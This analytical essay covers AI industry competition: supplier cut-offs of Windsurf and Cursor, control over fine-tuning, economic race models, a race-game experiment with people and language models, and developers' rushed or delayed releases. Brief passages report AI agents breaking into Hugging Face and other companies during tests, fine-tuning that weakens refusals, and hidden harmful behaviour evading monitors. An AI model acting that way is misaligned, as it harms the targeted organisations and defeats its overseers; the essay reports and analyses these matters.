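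These companies show that outsiders with enough users and money can gain more control over training by selling products. But one of them, Cursor, stopped being an outsider in August 2026, when SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it for $60 billion. SpaceX had trained Grok 4.5 "alongside Cursor" before the purchase, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Apart from any privacy settings they have, programmers who use such a tool have no say in what its owner trains on their work.

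### When a supplier cuts off a product company

Product companies that rely on someone else's model can lose access to it. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy the coding tool Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic ended Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic said it had limited capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf’s Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports*. Windsurf had offered to pay for all the capacity it needed. The shortage was evidently not the only reason, since an Anthropic co-founder also said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival was expected to buy.

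On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide Astra or later models. SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier, and OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract, and said Elon Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

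The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Grok Build is Cursor's new name. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The outputs matter because SpaceX could use them for distillation.

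*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the research firm IDC, interpreted the August decision as a competitive move that would strengthen OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. The new agreement makes that explanation less convincing, since OpenAI is now supplying its best model to a direct competitor of Codex. OpenAI may also have wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, a guess that Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* attributes to TechCrunch. OpenAI attributes the agreement to technical progress by both companies, but it hasn't published the new protections, so outsiders can't judge whether they address its August complaint.

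In both disputes, programmers could keep using the disputed models by paying for their own API accounts and connecting them to the tool. Cursor also offered models from several developers, and according to Tunguz, it said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic. A hospital that relied on a product built around one model would be worse off. The model's supplier might withdraw it because somebody had bought the software company, even though the hospital had no part in the sale.

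Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to forbid AI developers to cut off a customer for competing with them or to use a customer's data to build copies of its product. Software companies paid developers more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before. Nine in ten of the companies that the startup programme Y Combinator took on in summer 2025 were built around AI, and nearly all depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare these developers to railways and telephone companies, which governments required to serve customers on equal terms. The EU already has similar rules for large online platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend them to generative AI services.

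Such a rule would probably have stopped Anthropic from dropping Windsurf over a possible sale, although Anthropic could still have rationed its capacity evenly among customers. The Cursor case is harder because a supplier should be able to refuse a customer that breaks its contract, but OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, not to Cursor. OpenAI also said that Astra's abilities gave it more responsibility for how customers used the model. A fair-access law would need an exception for safety, which would give developers a reason to present commercial decisions as safety decisions. Equal access would also not give customers a say in training, so the hospital would get the same model on the same terms as everyone else but still be unable to change it.

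### What this means for oversight

A regulator's job could be easier if fewer companies controlled training. No regulator could test hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models, but an inspector could go to one company and examine a much shorter list. Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute, warned that closed models which customers can fine-tune are much closer in risk to open models than to other closed ones. Once OpenAI has ended fine-tuning and retired the old versions, customers will no longer be able to use fine-tuning to weaken its models' refusals.

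But fewer people could find and correct the developer's own mistakes. Suppose the model that drafts the discharge letters tends to leave out a warning about combining two common medicines. With the weights, the hospital could reproduce the error, retrain the model and share the corrected version with other hospitals. With API access, it could generate thousands of test letters to measure how often the warning is missing, then add an instruction to include it. If it had bought a finished product, it might not be able to tell whether the fault lay in the model, the seller's instructions or the way the software retrieved the records. It could report the problem and wait for a fix, but when the developer fixed the model, every hospital using the product could get the correction immediately, while downloaded copies would keep the fault until their owners updated them.

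Whether concentrating control over training helps therefore depends on where the danger comes from. Letting fewer customers train models makes sense if the main worry is that they will remove safeguards. But it also shuts out some of the people most likely to discover that a developer has trained something harmful into its own model, perhaps without noticing. A regulator could do some of this checking, but only if it had the staff and the legal right to examine the model properly.

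Outside researchers need to train models to study how training changes model behaviour. Some have used OpenAI's service to run such experiments on GPT-4o. Redwood expects Tinker to make this research easier and lead to more safety studies that use reinforcement learning on large models. Most of that work will have to use open-weight models, though, and the results may not apply to the strongest closed ones.

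Outsiders can also underestimate a model they can test only through an API. A tester who ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 without OpenAI's two special settings would have measured about a third of the score it could reach with them. The benchmark's organisers exclude such settings from their verified results to compare models fairly. This is reasonable for a ranking, but a regulator would want to know what the model can do with the developer's best tools.

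A developer could let outsiders run training experiments without giving them the weights. Redwood argues that a training service like Tinker would support most of the research that developers' own staff do, while the weights stay on a server that records every request. A developer could offer the same arrangement to regulators or vetted researchers. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations would still need more direct access. Redwood also says it is unclear whether a developer could detect a user who trained harmful behaviour into a model and hid it from the monitors.

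## Why does competition speed up development and release?

A developer that moves faster keeps most of what it gains from speed but bears only part of the risk it creates. Suppose three developers are worth $300 billion each, and one of them can finish its next model a month early by cutting tests. This would win it $5 billion of business from the other two, but add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that ruins all three companies. The added risk costs each company $3 billion on average, so the developer that cuts tests still comes out $2 billion ahead.

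The other two companies can make the same calculation. If all three cut a month, none takes business from the others, the chance of an accident rises by three points, and each company is $9 billion worse off. All three would prefer a rule against this. People outside the industry might want a stricter rule, because the calculation leaves out the harm an accident would do to them.

Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. A race model is a mathematical model of rivals who gain by being first and share the risk that speed creates. Researchers use these models to work out how large this effect might be and what could reduce it.

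### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and most later work on AI races cites it.

Each team in the model has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that chooses 0.7 therefore lowers its score by 0.7 and has a 30% chance of disaster if it wins. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of losing to a successful rival depends on the level of enmity between teams, and at an enmity of 1 it is 0, the same as a disaster.

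Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

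Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because teams can see when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation, and in this example speed is worth too little on average to justify any risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners. When all the capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to lower its safety level to the size of its lead, or the rival could overtake it by being more reckless. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

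More teams usually mean more risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the first row rises from 0% to 60%. The effect of information is less consistent. If enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only about themselves. Teams in this model choose their safety levels only once, so they can't respond when a rival cuts back on safety. Real developers can, and this affects the results of later models.

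### Why three developers might take 18 months instead of 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster developers would go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three developers each divide their computing power between serving customers (45% in the baseline), research that makes models more capable (50%) and safety research (5%). Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Research gets easier as the models improve, but four times as much computing power only doubles its speed. With the baseline shares, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the share for capability research lengthens it to only 22 months, because a slower developer has more chips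 by the time it reaches each later stage.

The danger at any moment is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Gan mainly has in mind a loss of control over AI. The first term, h, is the danger of having a model as capable as the current one. The variable v is how fast capability is rising, and k is the danger of each step up, since nobody fully knows a stronger model's properties before training it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. A year of safety research at the baseline rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later stage by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

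Slower development gives safety research more time, but it also means more months with dangerous models. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the baseline, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

The developers also compete for a commercial prize worth three times as much as the business each would have anyway. Every month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. If all the developers arrive a month earlier, their chances of winning stay the same.

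Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce H before a developer would accept it. If one rule sets the research share for all three companies, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the loss from receiving the money a month later. A developer that decides alone bears only a third of the loss its speed inflicts on the three companies, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. The chance of taking the prize from a rival adds another 7.5 points, for a total of 8.25. A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces H by about 33 times as much as the common rule would require.

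| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They decide separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

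The common rule is close to a ban on capability research. Developers still finish in under six years because their computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time, so even 0.06% of it eventually exceeds what they used for research at the start of the race. Investors seem unlikely to keep doubling the number of chips every six months while models barely improve. The version with a 12-month limit seems more realistic, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

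The prize accounts for either 91% or 39% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, depending on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If developers first have to count all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the damage needs only a third as much incentive to speed up as one that counts all of it.

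These percentages are less informative than they look because Gan didn't measure how strongly the market rewards a head start. Gan instead assumed that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and chose the contest strength that makes this their best option. The percentage attributed to the contest is therefore whatever is left after accounting for impatience and the externality.

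The 75% risk from racing is also an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%. If the risk from racing is below about 12%, impatience and the externality are enough to push research past 50% in the model, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5–10%, though those estimates don't assume a race at full speed.

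The model's payoff also omits revenue from customers, even though serving them takes 45% of a developer's computing power. Including this revenue would give a developer a reason to slow down, since it could sell the chips it no longer needed for research, but also a reason to speed up, since better models attract more customers. I therefore trust the direction of Gan's result more than its size.

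### Audits, openness and restraint by one company

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and every developer still gains as much as before by getting ahead. Audits could reduce the danger by making developers do more safety research, but developers might respond by racing harder. If every developer had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the racing developers in the model would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on capability research would lower it to 4.1%.

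Restraint by one company doesn't achieve much either. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the common rule would achieve. The company also gives up most of its chance of winning the prize, so it would be tempted to break its promise.

Full openness works much better in the model. If all three developers publish their capability findings immediately, none can get ahead. One developer's extra research also brings forward its own arrival at powerful AI by only a third as much as before, because the effect is spread across all three, but it adds the same hazard. Each developer therefore has less reason to hurry, and all three voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

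Openness would probably reduce racing less in practice than in Gan's analysis. A developer that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, and it can keep its most valuable findings secret. Publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal how to train the next one. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use whatever the three developers publish, and doesn't count criminal misuse of open models as part of the hazard. The result gives a reason to think that secrecy encourages racing, but it is a weak argument for publishing any particular model.

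### Would rivals slow down too?

Other economists are more hopeful about restraint by one company. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down in response.

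Gan's model can produce the same response, but only if the prize is large enough. With three developers, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each developer has anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that business, so small acts of restraint have no effect on rivals. With five developers, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than fifteen times that business. Nobody knows the real ratio, so these models don't show whether rivals would follow one developer's voluntary pause.

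Both models suggest that more competitors make the race riskier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that beyond a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects the technology to do more harm than good. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, every company loses 120 in a disaster, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A company with no rivals would expect to lose 10 by building the AI, so it wouldn't build it. But if two rivals will build it anyway, staying out means an expected loss of 60. Joining them gives the company a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no disaster, which cuts its expected loss to about 43. This may help explain why some executives invest billions in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation.

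In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, unlike companies in the models above. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any moment.

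In one of their examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress adds 2 to the growth rate of its profits, and its rival's progress subtracts 1. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 in growth, so they race when the rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in growth, so racing remains an equilibrium unless the rate of disaster is above 1.

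At rates between 0.5 and 1, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. At a rate of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 if both hold back and about 0.34 if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets slightly less by slowing down than by racing if its rival races on, so both firms would like to cooperate but neither wants to slow down first. Cooperation is also easier to start early. A leader that is only a little beyond what safety research can handle will pause and let its rival catch up, but one that is far beyond it may keep racing permanently because it would lose too much by waiting.

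In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote them in *Racing to Ruin*, which examines what happens when a firm can stop but can't restart. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, or if each strongly doubts that the other would ever stop, they may race until disaster strikes. Somewhat faster detection can backfire, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

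### What people and language models did in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people compete for money in a simulated race. They analysed the decisions of 338 participants recruited online, each of whom ran an imaginary company against one competitor. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

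If both companies played Safe, each earned 1.0 for the round, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2.0. If they chose differently, the one that played Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. In any single round, a company therefore earned more by playing Unsafe, whatever the other chose. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each time, and the company ahead at the end won 100, or 50 in a tie.

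The danger came at the end. A player who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability of

maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds with a maximum of 60% would therefore have a 20% chance of losing everything. For a game of nine rounds, the average length, the rules imply these expected earnings:

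| Player's strategy | Rival always plays Safe | Rival always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109 | 61 |
| Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 49 | 27 |
| Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to the two strategies does best by copying the rival. But mutual safety is fragile even at 90%, because playing Unsafe for a single round against a rival who always plays Safe wins the prize and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

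The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The data did not support either of the experimenters' predictions, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often.

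The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experimenters also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need retesting. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game tests how people respond to a rival but not whether they ignore harm to others.

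*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People also varied much more from one another. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, human games appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

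It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this closely in only one model, the small and older Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the game was given a different story under the same rules. These results are weak evidence of how an AI that advised a real company would behave, and a model whose average is close to the human average may still play differently from a person.

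### Racing to develop and racing to release

Most race models cover the development of AI but not its release. In Gan's model, developers compete to reach a level of capability, and the danger comes from training and having the AI systems. If a developer postponed its launch but continued research at full speed, the risk in Gan's model would not change.

The basic incentive still applies to release. A developer that skips a month of testing may win customers from its rivals, while others share the harm if the model helps attackers. But the estimates of 18 and 69 months don't apply to release, because they measure research time. Once a model exists, a developer can put it on sale within weeks.

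*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if a catastrophe would ruin a company whether it or its rival deployed first, making the catastrophe worse does nothing to discourage early deployment. The company would suffer the same loss either way, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. This reasoning usually doesn't apply to smaller accidents, because the company responsible faces lawsuits and loses customers while its rivals may not. Competition should therefore leave developers more careful about smaller accidents than about shared catastrophes.

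Holding a model back can also make rivals less willing to slow down. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. If that delay is six months and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of three months' full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can then cooperate only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could solve this problem without requiring the models' release.

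This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. Companies can respond over months of development, so openness about progress probably helps. In the last days before a launch, they may not have time to respond, and news that a rival is close could lead a developer to cut its tests short.

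A developer with a long lead may gain by not releasing if release helps its rivals catch up. Under Gan's formula, a developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If the rivals could use distillation to halve its lead, its chance would fall to 44%. With a prize worth three times its other business, the loss would equal about a third of the value of that business, and release would have to bring in more than that to be worthwhile. Close competition encourages release. A developer with a lead of only one month has little to lose from copying, since its chance is just 35% to begin with, and it risks losing customers if a rival launches first.

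Close competition also weakens the safety reasons for waiting. Landolt and colleagues describe a developer that weighs the benefit of giving defenders early access against what it loses by releasing later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which studies the release of finished models, adds that the benefit of withholding one depends on whether attackers could get a substitute elsewhere and how quickly defenders can put the model to use. If a rival is about to release something similar, a developer that waits another month loses a month of sales and may give defenders only a few extra days.

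## What have developers done when rivals were close?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

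The evidence that competition led OpenAI to rush GPT-4o comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in September 2024 that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference and draw attention away from it. The newspaper's unnamed sources also said a later analysis found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated persuasion as a medium risk, and the company's rules allowed it to release models with that rating. There is therefore better evidence that OpenAI rushed the release than that the rush caused harm.

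### Short tests and late safety reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. Testers had had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said automated tests had made its testing faster.

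Both explanations could be true. The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline, because testers in 2022 and 2023 had to work out what to look for, while those in 2025 could reuse earlier tests. But automation can't help much with dangers that people discover only by using a model for weeks.

Several developers also released models before they had published safety reports on them. The evidence that competition was responsible varies a lot.

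| Model | Launch | Safety report | Evidence that competition was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | August 2024 | Press reports that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that it was launching models faster to keep up with the industry |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | Little; OpenAI said the model was not at the frontier and didn't need a report |
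| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | Little beyond the timing |

Google said the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that the report would come with the full release. When a report is late, customers start using the model before outsiders can check the company's reasoning. The company may still have finished its tests before release and written up the results afterwards.

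Anthropic had the same rivals and published its report on Claude Opus 4 on the day the model launched in May 2025. Close competition evidently doesn't force a developer to publish late, though it may make publishing on time harder.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A developer can also respond to competition by changing its rules. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened. It would also have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

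OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model will explain how to make a pathogen, a refusal from ChatGPT mostly sends the attacker to the rival. The argument is reasonable, but it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose that company blocks half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than its rival. The only other limit would be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

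Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024. In February 2026, the company went further and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its original 2023 policy had promised to pause developing stronger models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

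Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

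This is the clearest case in the record, because the company itself named competition as a reason for weakening a commitment. The first condition would also be hard to meet in a close race. In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to defend staying in the race with an idea he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company can show that a safety practice works, attract staff because of it and so push its rivals to copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

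He admits that the strategy works best for the leader, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If the industry's best practices are still inadequate, he thinks, the improvement in safety doesn't make up for the faster race. Recruits' remarks are weak evidence for the net benefit, since they show that rivals noticed a practice but not how much the field sped up.

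Companies sometimes drop commitments without much publicity. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level of its safety rules, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without defining ASL-4 in the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main list of changes on its website did not mention the dropped commitment, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did. Competition may have contributed, but Obsolete offers no direct evidence that it did.

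### When developers held back

Developers have also delayed launches when rivals were close behind. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Other companies were hurrying to release models, and Amodei was completing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei called the delay painful. It was short, but Anthropic could not have known beforehand that the tests would turn out well.

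OpenAI gave up more in September 2026. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests and that OpenAI cancelled the launch on the eve of its own developer conference. By contrast, OpenAI had apparently hurried its tests of GPT-4o because of a conference date.

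OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another serious incident could have driven away customers or led to tougher regulation. Caution motivated by reputation is real, but it may fade once people forget the incident.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. At the same time, it stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though not for safety research.

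The pause in general release affects the public most directly, but it did not remove any product from the market. Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public was probably a larger commercial sacrifice.

Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

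Forecasters at the AI Futures Project got a much smaller number in December 2026, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In their model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. The two judgments could both be right, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead while the world gains little time, much as Gan's race model predicts when one company slows down alone.

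The six-week delay also came while development was speeding up, so Anthropic could take it and still be well ahead of its old schedule. Shortly before the essay, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

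Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

The day before Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). They objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reported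 more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The delay twelve days later can't be explained simply as a response to the statement, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the business. The signatories have a good case that Anthropic dropped a promise that might have bound it at an inconvenient time. The training delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without such a promise, but it can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

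### What outsiders can check

Outsiders mostly learn about hurried tests from unhappy employees and about delays from company announcements. Both sources are selective, because an employee who thinks the tests were adequate has little reason to call a journalist, and a company has little reason to announce that it considered a delay and decided against it.

Some disclosures also come late. On 18 September 2026, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. KTVU says Google disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. In July, Anthropic announced three similar break-ins by its own models, which it had found in a review of 141,000 test runs. Its announcement came nine days after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. Without OpenAI's disclosure, some of these incidents might have stayed private for much longer.

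Even a complete list of launches would not show what each company would have done without rivals. A developer might rush because a competitor is close, because it needs revenue, or because it believes the model is safe. Statements about motive help, as with GPT-4o and Anthropic's policy change, but there are few. Nobody can estimate from this record how much competition shortened OpenAI's tests.

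Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily calculate what it gave up, since they don't know what would have happened otherwise. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's. They could check a claim such as the delay from November to January against the internal schedule. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised such access, but thezvi reports that evaluators have not received all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

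### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has also complained about this lack of information. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. They said its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had come "at a real competitive cost". They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and go beyond each limit only with proof of adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

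They suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure progress towards those limits. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a lower number means better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

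Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Exame reports that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68–0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they would be. He did not propose that range as the limit.

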